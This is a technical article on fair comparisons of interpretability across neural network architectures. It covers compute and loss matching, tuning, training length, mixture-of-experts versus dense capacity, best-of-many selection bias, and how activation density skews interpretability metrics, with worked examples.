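A team choosing a network to train usually has a fixed budget and wants to know which design would give it the more interpretable model. Researchers can test this with compute matching, which means training every architecture with the same number of arithmetic operations and accepting whatever loss each one reaches. The result therefore includes any interpretability a model gains by being weaker, which loss matching would remove. Researchers can rarely match compute and loss at once, because one design usually reaches a lower loss than the other with the same compute.

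### How the two rules can disagree

Suppose that after *C* units of compute a conventional design reaches a loss of 3.0 − 0.1 log₂ *C*, and a new design reaches 3.2 − 0.1 log₂ *C*. Each doubling of compute lowers either loss by 0.1 nats, so the new design needs four times as much compute to reach the same loss. Suppose also that both designs have fewer clear neurons as they improve:

| Compute | Conventional: loss | Conventional: clear neurons | New: loss | New: clear neurons |
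|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 60% | 3.2 | 65% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 50% | 3.0 | 55% |
| 16 | 2.6 | 40% | 2.8 | 45% |

The new design always has 5 percentage points more clear neurons than the conventional one at equal compute, but 5 points fewer at equal loss. At a loss of 3.0, for example, 60% of the conventional model's neurons are clear, compared with 55% of the new one's. A team that used 4 units of compute to train the new design would get a more readable model than if it had trained the conventional design with the same compute. But the conventional design could have reached the same loss with 1 unit and had even more clear neurons. A higher share of clear neurons at equal compute therefore means little unless the researchers also report the losses and check whether a conventional model trained with less compute would do better on both measures.

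Real designs can differ in efficiency by more than a factor of four. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built a language model that passes its activations through a sparse bottleneck in every layer, so that the computation after it depends on a few active features out of a very large set. Their 1.3-billion-parameter version reached a loss of 2.81 after 20 billion tokens. The loss-matched baseline, an ordinary transformer of the same depth and width, reached 2.83 after 3 billion tokens. On steering and fine-grained causal interventions, the new model's built-in features outperformed those of an SAE trained on an ordinary transformer.

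Mack and colleagues estimate that their design needs 8 to 14 times as much compute to train to a similar capability. With equal compute, the ordinary transformer could have trained on roughly 24 to 42 billion tokens, and its loss would presumably have been much lower. To match the new model's loss, the transformer trained on only 15% as much text, so part of the difference in interpretability could come from the length of training.

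### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where the active parameters are the ones the network uses on a given token. For each token, a weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when training works out how to adjust the weights. A model with 1 billion active parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The estimate omits some of the arithmetic in attention, which grows with the length of the text.

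The formula greatly underestimates training compute if researchers count only nonzero weights. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For such a network with 1 billion weights, counting only the 1 million nonzero ones gives 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, a thousandth of the figure for a dense network of the same size. Training it on present hardware takes the full 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, because graphics processors multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time, including the zeros.

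Software can skip the zeros, but only by using slower circuits. According to Gao and colleagues, the block-multiplying units in Nvidia's H100 chip perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. They found that skipping zeros is worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. Even then, computing the weight updates requires multiplying two dense matrices, and their optimizer keeps running averages for every weight, including those at zero.

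Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, for both training and use. A sparse model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations would therefore be about as capable as a dense one trained with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸. Their finding that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller applies to models with equal loss, so it doesn't show how the circuits would compare if the dense model had the same compute and was therefore far stronger.

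Sparse activations cause a similar accounting problem. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model that keeps only the 8 strongest of the 8,192 neurons in each layer and sets the others to zero. Counting only those 8 would greatly understate the compute, because the network has to calculate all 8,192 values to find the strongest. It could skip work only in the later step, when neurons pass on their output. A dense network with the same number of neurons is therefore the closest match in compute.

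Korznikov and colleagues tested that baseline and a loss-matched one, which needed only 1,024 neurons per layer. All the models trained on the same 4.9 billion tokens of children's stories, so they matched the loss without cutting training short. GPT-4o-mini then described 100 neurons from each model and used its descriptions to predict which new passages would activate them. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model, 67% for the equally wide dense model and 61% for the loss-matched one, compared with 50% for guessing. The sparse model's lead over both baselines is much larger than the sampling error. However, the models all used one seed, and the sparse model's neurons fire far less often, which may make them easier to describe.

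The penalty for an interpretable design isn't always this large. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares models with and without a module that routes predictions through named concepts, at matched compute budgets. The module shifted the scaling curve by a small amount that stayed constant as the models grew, and it accounts for 4% of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. But some of the study's interpretability metrics, such as the share of a prediction that passes through concepts, apply only to models with the module. Researchers can use these metrics to test whether this design improves with compute, but not whether it is more interpretable than an ordinary transformer trained on the same budget.

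Operation counts also don't include the time spent moving data. Mack and colleagues point out that in a network with many rarely used experts, fetching an expert's weights from memory can take much longer than the arithmetic. Two models with the same operation count can therefore take very different amounts of time to train, so a fair report also gives the hours of training on a named chip.

### Sparsely gated linear neurons

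Most of these designs use extra compute to gain interpretability. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) proposes a design intended to improve both interpretability and compute efficiency. It replaces a transformer's feedforward layers, which contain its neurons, with a very large pool of neurons that the network uses a few at a time. Schug calls the layer *sgatlin*, for sparsely gated linear neurons.

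For each token, a small gating network scores the available neurons and selects the best 8. Scoring them one by one would be expensive, so it gives each neuron a position in a square grid and scores only the rows and columns. With 10,000 neurons this takes 200 scores, 100 for the rows and 100 for the columns, and a neuron's score combines those of its row and column. The layer then computes

output = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ (*a*ᵢ · *z*) *b*ᵢ

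where *z* is the layer's input, the sum runs over the 8 selected neurons, *g*ᵢ is a neuron's gating score, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are its input and output weights. Sixteen such pools work in parallel and the layer adds up their outputs. In a model with 4 billion parameters, each layer has 160,000 neurons and uses 128 of them for any token, or 0.08%.

Unusually, the neurons have no activation function. Once the gating network has made its selection, the rest of the layer is a simple linear map, which is much easier to analyze. Schug expected this to help interpretability, and it also helped performance. At the largest budget, a model with 1.2 billion parameters had a perplexity of 18.2, and adding any of three common activation functions raised this to between 20.6 and 21.1. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the increase corresponds to about 0.13 to 0.15 nats.)

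Schug compared the layer with two dense designs and two that use experts, at four budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations. At each budget, he trained models of several sizes and adjusted the number of tokens so that every run used the same compute, a method called an *isoFLOP* comparison. Sgatlin achieved competitive perplexity at all four budgets, and the expert-based designs generally beat the dense ones. The largest budget was a twentieth of the 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations in the example above, so the ranking might change at the scale of modern models. Schug also cautions that training time can differ between models that use the same number of operations, because current chips favor dense arithmetic.

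The evidence on interpretability comes from a separate four-layer model trained on children's stories. Schug recorded which neurons the gating network selected for each token and found that related tokens often used similar sets. Character names clustered together near the pronouns, and the tokens with sets closest to that of "dog" included other animals. However, the tokens with sets closest to that of "wore" had no apparent connection in meaning.

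He also tested whether the selection affects the model's predictions. He took pairs of prompts such as "The turtle was", which the stories usually continue with "slow", and ran one prompt with the neurons selected for the other. This moved the prediction toward the other prompt's adjective, but only moderately. The effect was larger when he changed the selection at the noun than at the last word, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact as soon as it reaches the noun.

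These experiments show that sgatlin's neurons have some readable structure, but they include no dense model for comparison. A dense model's neurons might also form clusters of names and animals. The compute-matched experiment measured only perplexity. Scoring those models with an automated interpretability metric would directly test whether sgatlin is more interpretable at equal training compute.

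### Equal tuning

Researchers also use compute to choose training settings, especially the *learning rate*, which controls how far each step moves the weights. An architecture with badly chosen settings wastes part of its training compute and looks weaker than it is. Researchers tend to know the best settings for their own design and put less work into tuning the baseline. *FON* (2026) compares a new language model with established ones. All the models share settings chosen while the new one was in development, and the paper is unusual in stating that any resulting bias was not removed.

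Tuning can reverse the ranking of two architectures. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) compares a four-layer transformer with a design that applies a few shared blocks repeatedly. With the same settings for both, the transformer had the lower loss, 4.70 against 4.90. After Han tried eight combinations of settings for each, the new design had the lower loss, 4.31 against 4.54. The search used a single seed, so the second result is tentative. Giving each design eight trials also did not equalize compute, because a training step takes two to three times as long in the new design.

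Different architectures need different learning rates, so giving them all the same rate doesn't make a comparison fair. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that networks limited to three possible weight values work best with a learning rate about ten times higher than ordinary networks do. Gao and colleagues multiply the learning rate by 1/√*L*₀, where *L*₀ is the number of nonzero weights, so a network with 1 in 1,000 of its weights nonzero gets a rate about 32 times higher than a dense one. They also search for the best rate in every experiment. Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, trained their SoLU models with settings chosen for conventional models.

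Equal tuning means searching equally hard for each architecture's best settings. This takes little compute for tiny models. *Tasklets* (2026) tried three learning rates for each of 24 architectures on 16 tasks, and all 1,152 runs took about 134 hours on a consumer graphics card. Tuning large models is expensive. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and each of the largest runs cost about $100,000. He first searched a wide range of learning rates, then trained every design at its best two or three. The search range must also be wide enough to contain the best value. Schug chose the settings for all his designs by trying 18 combinations on a dense model. The best combination had the highest learning rate, the highest weight decay and the longest warm-up he had tried, so even the dense model might have done better outside that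 range.

Allen-Zhu's results suggest how much tuning matters. His ordinary transformer with 8 billion parameters scored 2.5 points higher on ten benchmarks than one Nvidia trained on the same data with the same budget. The architectural change he was testing, which mixes information between neighboring tokens, added only 0.8 points at that size on a broader set of benchmarks. He also notes that careful tuning nearly eliminates most differences between architectures at a smaller scale, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. At that scale, researchers may be able to match models on both compute and performance.

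These studies measured capability, but tuning can also affect interpretability directly. *Network Dissection* (2017) trained several variants of one image network and found that batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, made the network's units less interpretable but hardly changed accuracy (50.5% against about 50.0%). A team that selects settings by interpretability score for its own design and by loss for the baseline could therefore create a gap in interpretability even if architecture had no effect, so both models need the same selection rule.

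### Training length

Models trained with equal compute can see different numbers of tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens uses as much compute as one with 2 billion parameters trained on 10 billion. Such differences are likely in IsoFLOP comparisons, because each architecture can have whatever size works best at a given compute budget. If interpretability changes during training, the model trained on more tokens may score higher or lower for that reason alone.

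Whether interpretability rises or falls during training seems to depend on the model and the score. ResNet-50's units became harder to interpret after the first epoch. Gao and colleagues likewise found that training their sparse models on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. *TopK Language Models* (2025) found the opposite in language models that keep only their strongest activations. It measured the variety of tokens and meanings that activate each neuron, and found that the most specialized neurons became more specialized during training. For example, one neuron in layer 22 gradually came to represent the concept "work".

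Some studies also train models so briefly that their scores may not apply to fully trained ones. *FON* trains its models on about 2.7 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in the worked example above, and limits its conclusions to undertrained models.

Because the effect can go either way, researchers need to measure it for each architecture by scoring checkpoints saved at the same token counts. Barez and colleagues note that public model collections with saved checkpoints, such as Pythia, have made it possible to study training this way. Korznikov and colleagues released checkpoints at every 10% of training for all 35 of their models, so other researchers could check whether the sparse model leads throughout training or only at the end.

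When the score depends on an SAE, the SAE's training length matters too. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) tracked how monosemantic SAE features were during training and found that the scores rose and fell in phases, which differed with the network the SAE was trained on. If two SAEs are trained for the same number of steps, one could therefore stop when its score is high and the other when its score is low. Scoring each SAE at several points late in its training would show whether the gap between architectures is larger than these fluctuations.

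## Equalizing parameters, units and probes

Two networks that take the same amount of compute to train can differ in how much they store and how many parts a researcher can inspect. The difference is greatest between dense networks, which run all their neurons on every token, and *mixture-of-experts* models, which hold many blocks of neurons and run only a few at a time. Researchers use "capacity" for several of these quantities, and matching two models on one usually leaves the others unequal.

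### Four kinds of capacity

Capacity can mean a network's total parameters, its active parameters, or the number of units a researcher can choose from. The measuring tool also has a capacity, which is the number of neurons a probe may read or the number of features an SAE may learn.

Three open models from the Allen Institute for AI show how far these quantities can diverge. The parameter counts come from Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, and the neuron counts follow from the layer sizes that Herbst and colleagues list:

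| | OLMo-1B (dense) | OLMo-7B (dense) | OLMoE-1B-7B (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.3 billion | 6.9 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Active parameters | 1.3 billion | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Feedforward neurons | 131,072 | 352,256 | 1,048,576 |
| Neurons run per token | 131,072 | 352,256 | 131,072 |
| Layers or experts to probe | 16 | 32 | 1,024 |

OLMoE is similar to OLMo-1B in active parameters and to OLMo-7B in total parameters, but it has eight times as many neurons as OLMo-1B and three times as many as OLMo-7B. No single dense model matches it on every measure, so it makes sense to compare it with two. Where possible, *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) compares each mixture-of-experts model with one dense model of similar active size and another of similar total size.

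A network with more total parameters may have room to represent more concepts with a dedicated neuron each. Gurnee and colleagues probed seven dense models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that larger models represented concepts with fewer neurons on average. Some concepts gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, some split into finer concepts, and many didn't change.

A model with more active parameters does more computation on each token and is usually stronger, so comparing it with one that has fewer brings back the problem of unequal loss. The active parameter count is also only a rough guide to how much of a network contributes to performance. In *Mixture of Neuron Experts*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2025) removed the least active parameters from the experts that the router had selected. They could remove up to 60% of those experts' parameters with almost no drop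 in performance, and performance fell sharply only after they removed more than 90%.

Having more units raises any score that depends on the best one. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained small transformers on chess games and tested whether single neurons tracked facts about the board. For each fact they took the F1 of the best neuron, then averaged over facts. Dense models scored higher as their layers got wider. The widest layers reached 0.53, while an SAE trained on a model with layers a quarter as wide reached 0.45. Yang and colleagues think this is because width reduces superposition, which is plausible, but having more neurons also gives the search more chances to find a good one. The same uncertainty affects their comparison of a dense model (0.356) with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model (0.424). They strictly matched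 active parameters, which left 4,096 neurons to search in the dense layer and 16,384 in the mixture-of-experts layer.

Unequal measuring tools can give different results even for identical networks. A probe that reads 64 neurons uses 8% of an expert with 768 neurons but less than 1% of a dense layer with 9,728. An SAE with more features can divide the same activations into narrower concepts, which may be easier to describe.

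### Experts against dense layers

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small *router* scores every expert for the current token and selects the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is

*y* = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*)

where *x* is the input, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ is its routing weight, which is zero for experts the router did not select. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the layer uses two. In one common version, a softmax over the two selected scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two experts never run. The *routing sparsity* is the number of active experts divided by the total, so a smaller ratio means sparser routing. It is 2/4 in this example and 8/64 in OLMoE.

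Each expert processes only part of the text, so fewer concepts may compete for its neurons. Herbst and colleagues tested whether this makes the neurons less polysemantic in real language models. They probed six dense models and six mixture-of-experts models for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX documents (such as the numerator of a fraction), 20 elements of computer code and 10 simple properties of text (such as containing a digit). They paired models by active parameter count, within the same family where possible.

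For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples, and recorded each neuron's activation *h*ⱼ. They ranked the neurons in a layer or expert by

*a*ⱼ = | mean of *h*ⱼ on positive examples − mean of *h*ⱼ on negative examples |

and trained a linear probe on the top *k*, for *k* = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. If a concept is spread over many neurons, F1 should start low and rise with *k*.

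The experts scored higher, and the gap was largest at *k* = 1, where they often had nearly perfect scores and the dense models did poorly. This held in all four concept categories. Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts, beat its dense counterparts but scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

OLMoE-1B-7B also scored higher than OLMo-7B, which has as many total parameters and about five times as many active ones. Herbst and colleagues concluded that sparse routing, not raw capacity, was the main cause.

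This comparison makes total size an unlikely explanation, but the two models differ in more than routing. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a pair with the same names and reports that OLMoE trained on 5 trillion tokens and OLMo-7B on 2.5 trillion. OLMoE's corpus also contained more code and mathematics, which could affect the results because 32 of the 58 concepts concern code and LaTeX. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in data is a possible confounder. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters for a controlled comparison with a mixture-of-experts model. Probing a pair like that would be a cleaner test.

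### Picking the best of many candidates

For each concept and each *k*, Herbst and colleagues reported only the model's best score. They chose the best of 16 layers in OLMo-1B, a dense model, and the best expert from any layer in the mixture-of-experts models, out of 1,024 in OLMoE and 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They say they wanted an upper bound for each architecture and didn't want to miss a concept by looking in the wrong layer. But the maximum over more candidates tends to be higher even if the candidates are no better.

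Suppose every candidate has the same true F1, and each score includes normally distributed measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of 16 independent scores will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the true value, or about 0.053. The best of 1,000 will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above it, or about 0.097. The model with more candidates would appear to lead by about 0.044 even though its neurons are no better.

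Whether this happened depends on which data the researchers used to choose the winner. They trained each probe on 75% of its tokens and calculated F1 on the remaining 25%. They don't mention a third portion for choosing the layer or expert, or say which scores they ranked. If they ranked the test scores, each winner's reported F1 is partly due to luck, more so for the models with experts.

The noise was probably unequal too. Herbst and colleagues probed an expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. If the router spread tokens evenly, an OLMoE expert would receive an eighth of the 5,000, which leaves about 156 for testing, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. The table shows how much the best score would exceed the truth if every probe were right on 80% of tokens, using accuracy instead of F1 to keep the calculation simple:

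| Model | Experts used per token | Candidates | Test tokens each | Expected excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | dense | 16 | 1,250 | 0.02 |
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 1,250 | 0.02 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | 312 | 0.06 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 156 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | 78 | 0.15 |

The real excess is probably smaller. Experts differ in how well they represent a concept, so the highest score usually reflects real quality as well as chance, and candidates tested on some of the same tokens share some of their errors. Still, the excess grows as routing becomes sparser, the same trend Herbst and colleagues found. Their comparison across models can't separate the two explanations. The models also differ in size and training data, and Mixtral ran with its weights rounded to 8 bits because of memory limits.

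### When the router filters the test

Probing an expert only on its own tokens can also unbalance the classes. The original 5,000 tokens were half positive, but the tokens that reach a given expert may not be. If an expert specializes in LaTeX, nearly all the tokens it receives from a LaTeX probe's data could be positive. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, but they don't mention rebalancing the classes afterward.

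F1 is sensitive to this. A probe that ignores the neuron and always answers "yes" has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of positive examples, *p*. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

A probe that labels every example positive has an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data and 0.95 when 90% of the examples are positive. Choosing the best expert by F1 would then favor experts that receive mostly positive examples from the router, whether or not they contain a monosemantic neuron. This would also fit the finding that the gap was largest at *k* = 1, because a probe on such an expert scores near the maximum with one neuron, while a dense layer's probe needs more neurons to improve.

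The result can still hold, because the router is part of the architecture and an expert that runs only on LaTeX is informative in itself. But a high score for the router and one neuron together is weaker evidence about the neuron alone. AUROC would help separate the two, because a probe that ignores the neuron scores 0.5 whatever the share of positive examples. Researchers could also score expert neurons on all tokens, counting their activations as zero when the router skips their expert. Yang and colleagues did much the same in their chess experiment by multiplying each neuron's activation by its routing weight. This approach still credits the neuron for the router's choices, but it tests both architectures on the same examples.

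Interpretable neurons don't guarantee that a whole expert is easy to understand, either. Herbst and colleagues then treated the expert as the unit, and a language model's descriptions of most experts predicted their activity well, with F1 above 0.8. *RouterInterp* presents evidence that an expert specializes in a collection of separate, fine-grained features rather than one coherent domain. Such an expert could be polysemantic even if many of its neurons are monosemantic.

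### Fairer searches

The simplest way to correct for units that score highest by chance is to divide the data into three parts. Researchers train the probes on one part, choose the best layer or expert on another, and report its score on the last. If the best expert scores 0.95 on the selection data and 0.91 on the test data, they report 0.91. This removes the inflation due to chance, but not the real advantage of having more units. If experts vary in quality, the best of 1,024 will usually be better than the best of 16 on new data too.

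That real advantage matters to someone who wants to know whether a model has a clear neuron for a concept anywhere. To find out whether its neurons are clearer in general, researchers need to search the same number of neurons in each model. OLMo-1B has 8,192 neurons in each of its 16 layers, and an OLMoE expert has 1,024. A researcher could randomly divide each dense layer into eight groups of 1,024 neurons and draw eight experts from each OLMoE layer. This would give 128 groups and 128 experts, each set totaling 131,072 neurons. Pairing each dense group with an expert and probing it only on that expert's tokens would also equalize the class balance and the amount of test data. Repeating the draw many times and averaging the best scores would make the result less dependent on which experts were drawn.

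However, a random draw will often miss the one expert that handles a concept. Researchers can address this by plotting the best score against the number of neurons searched. If the experts lead at every point on the curve, their neurons are clearer in general. If they lead only when the search covers the whole model, their advantage comes from having more neurons to choose from.

Another option is to score a random sample of units instead of searching for the best one, as Yang and colleagues did in their experiment with ordinary text. They drew 1,000 neurons or features from each model and gave each a detection score, based on 100 passages that activated the unit and 100 that didn't. Their small mixture-of-experts model, which they had designed for interpretability, did about as well as an SAE trained on the small version of GPT-2, and their medium model did better. A larger pool doesn't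 raise the average of a random sample, so the number of units can't explain these scores. However, the small mixture-of-experts model had more active parameters than GPT-2 (180 million versus 124 million).

### Evidence from toy models and output coordinates

Toy models allow much tighter control of capacity, because researchers decide how many features exist. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. The dense network had 20 dimensions, and the mixture-of-experts networks divided the same 20 among 4, 10 or 20 experts, so total parameters were equal apart from the router.

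They measured superposition by the number of features stored per dimension. For a dense network with *m* dimensions and weight matrix *W*, this is ‖*W*‖² / *m*, where ‖*W*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A fully represented feature adds about 1 to the sum, so a result above 1 means that features must overlap. For experts, they averaged this measure across the experts, weighting each by how often the router used it. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and the average fell toward 1 as the number of experts rose. Features in different experts can't interfere with one another, and each expert handles only the features the router sends it.

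The dense network also had the lowest reconstruction loss at every level of feature sparsity, although networks with more experts came close. Part of the difference in superposition may therefore come from the experts storing less. In a separate set of tiny networks with two or three features, Chaudhari and colleagues matched active parameters instead and again found less superposition in most experts, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on which parameter count they matched. But these networks had no attention and did not predict text. The researchers also use "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap less, not that each has its own neuron. The toy results support the proposed mechanism for the probing result, but they don't show that a probe at *k* = 1 would find it.

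In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found a case in which an ordinary mixture-of-experts model scored lower than a dense one. They trained 19-layer language models on the same 10 billion tokens. The two models needed nearly the same arithmetic per token, but the mixture-of-experts model had 364 million parameters in total and the dense one had 104 million. From every layer of each model, the researchers sampled 100 of the 768 output coordinates, the numbers that a feedforward layer passes on to the rest of the network, so neither model had more candidates.

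A language model described each coordinate from 20 passages and rated how well the description fitted 20 others. The raw score was higher for the model with experts, at 0.630 against 0.573. But some descriptions are so vague that they fit almost anything, so Mankash and colleagues also rated each coordinate's passages against a description of a different coordinate. If *r* is the raw score and *q* is the score with the wrong description, then

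specificity = (*r* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

The wrong descriptions scored 0.495 for the model with experts and 0.317 for the dense model. This lowered specificity to 0.268 for the model with experts and 0.375 for the dense model, which reversed their ranking.

Herbst and colleagues probed neurons inside the experts, while these coordinates come after the layer has added the selected experts' outputs together, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. When Mankash and colleagues replaced the coordinates with random mixtures of them, specificity hardly changed in either model, so the original coordinates had no special meaning. A third design, in which each expert writes to its own coordinate, scored 0.523. It had 274 million parameters, fewer than the ordinary mixture-of-experts model, so extra total capacity can't explain its lead over that model. The scores come from one trained model of each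 design.

### Matching probes and dictionaries

For a fair comparison, probes on the two architectures need the same number of training examples as well as the same *k*. With 5,000 tokens, a dense layer's probe trains on 3,750, while an OLMoE expert's probe would have about 470 if routing were even. This puts experts at a disadvantage, especially at *k* = 64, where the probe has many more weights to fit. Gurnee and colleagues favor small values of *k* partly because a probe with few weights can memorize few accidental patterns. Training probes on shuffled labels can measure how much they memorize.

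The method of choosing the *k* neurons also affects the score. Ranking neurons by the difference between their means ignores how much their activations vary. Suppose one neuron's mean activation differs by 2 between positive and negative examples, with a standard deviation of 10, and another's differs by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first neuron ranks higher, although the second separates the examples almost perfectly. If one architecture has more neurons with large, noisy activations, its score at *k* = 1 will be too low. Gurnee and colleagues compare several ways of choosing neurons, including a search that provably finds the best set when *k* is small. Researchers could repeat a comparison with two of these methods to see whether the architectures rank in the same order.

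For SAEs, the corresponding choice is dictionary size, the number of features the SAE can learn. The easiest solution is to take activations from both networks at a point where they have the same width. Mankash and colleagues trained SAEs on the 768 outputs of each feedforward layer in both the dense model and their new design. Each SAE had 12,288 features, with 38 active at a time, so the dictionaries were equal in absolute size and in proportion to the layer.

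When layer widths differ, researchers can't equalize both the number of dictionary features and the ratio of features to layer width. For layers with 512 and 2,048 activations, dictionaries 16 times as wide would have 8,192 and 32,768 features, so the wider network would get four times as many features and could divide its concepts more finely. If both dictionaries had 16,384 features, they would be 32 times as wide as the narrow layer but only 8 times as wide as the other. The SAE for the wider layer might then leave more of its activations unexplained, and an SAE that reconstructs only the easy part of a layer can get a misleadingly high interpretability score.

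A good approach is to train SAEs with several dictionary sizes on each network, keeping the number of active features the same, and record how much of the activations each SAE reconstructs. Researchers can then compare interpretability at equal reconstruction, using equal random samples of features, and check whether the ranking holds at equal dictionary size and at equal ratio. They should report how many features each network needed, because an architecture that represents its input more simply may need a smaller dictionary, and matching on reconstruction alone would hide that benefit.

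Researchers can also train one dictionary on both networks. A *crosscoder* is an SAE variant in which each feature has two output directions, one for each network, so the same active features must reconstruct both networks' activations. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained one on the third layer of a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model with the same number of active parameters. They classified features by the relative strength of the two directions and found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 that belonged mainly to the dense model and 910 mainly to the mixture-of-experts model.

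A shared dictionary avoids the need to choose two sizes, but its limited number of features must then represent both networks. Training reduces the sum of their reconstruction errors, so it will favor the network with larger activations unless researchers rescale the activations first. Many features counted as shared pointed in unrelated or even opposite directions in the two networks, which is hard to interpret because separately trained networks have no common coordinates. The researchers didn't examine what the features meant, so the smaller number of expert-only features doesn't show that the model with experts is easier to understand.

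## Separating interpretability from how often units fire

An architecture that makes its units fire less often can change an interpretability score even if the units are no easier to understand. Some metrics give rarely firing units a high score by default and others give them a low one, so the same two networks can rank differently depending on the metric.

### How density moves a score

Suppose a unit's description is so vague that the scorer answers "active" every time. The description's F1 is then 2*p* / (1 + *p*), as for a probe that always answers "yes", where *p* is now the unit's activation density. This is 0.02 at a density of 0.01 and 0.46 at a density of 0.3, so a useless description gets a much higher F1 for a unit that fires often.

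Accuracy, the share of passages the scorer gets right, favors rare units instead. If a unit fires on a fraction *p* of passages, a scorer that always answers "inactive" has an accuracy of 1 − *p*, which is 0.99 when *p* is 0.01 and 0.70 when *p* is 0.3. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, the automated score in SAEBench, a common benchmark for SAEs, is this kind of accuracy, so it depends on the proportion of active passages in the test.

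Metrics also differ in how well they detect a description that is partly right but too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics by taking the correct label for a unit and randomly applying it to extra inputs until it covered twice as many. A reliable metric should then give a lower score. For an ideal unit, whose correct label matches its activity perfectly, the arithmetic works out as follows:

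| Description | Density | F1 | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "active" | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Always "active" | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Twice too broad | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Twice too broad | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

For the rare unit, accuracy and AUROC barely drop when half of the description's predictions are wrong. In tests on real vision and language models, the extra labels noticeably lowered AUROC for only 59% of units, but lowered F1 and correlation for more than 99%.

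F1 can therefore be used to detect a bad description at any density, but F1 scores still aren't fairly comparable between units with different densities. Suppose a scorer catches 90% of active passages and wrongly flags 5% of inactive ones for two units. Its F1 is 0.26 for a unit with a density of 0.01 and 0.89 for one with a density of 0.3, because the rarer unit has far more inactive passages per active one and therefore more false positives per correct detection.

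Researchers often avoid this by testing equal numbers of active and inactive passages, as Yang and colleagues did with 100 of each. The baseline is then the same for every unit, but overly broad descriptions of rare units become hard to detect. Suppose a unit fires on 0.1% of passages, and its description fits all of those plus 2% of the rest. In a balanced test, the description is right 99% of the time. In ordinary text, only about 1 in 21 passages that fit the description activate the unit. Densities this low occur in architecture comparisons. In Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model, 8 of 8,192 neurons are active at a time, so the average density is about 0.1%.

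*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight SAE features with automated scores above 0.9 that never fired on new passages written to fit their descriptions. Three may have failed to fire because the new passages opened with the relevant text. The other five suggest that a high-scoring description can still fit plenty of text on which the feature does not fire.

In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a judge sees four active and four inactive passages per feature. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of active passages the judge matches to the feature's description and the share of inactive ones it rejects. A judge that answers "active" every time therefore scores zero, however often the feature fires. But four random inactive passages rarely expose a description that is only somewhat too broad. A description that wrongly fits 2% of inactive text would still get a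 perfect score 92% of the time (0.98⁴).

### Rare units that are easy to describe

A unit that fires only on the token "import" can be described in one short phrase, and the description will probably be right. But a network with thousands of such units may do most of its computation outside them.

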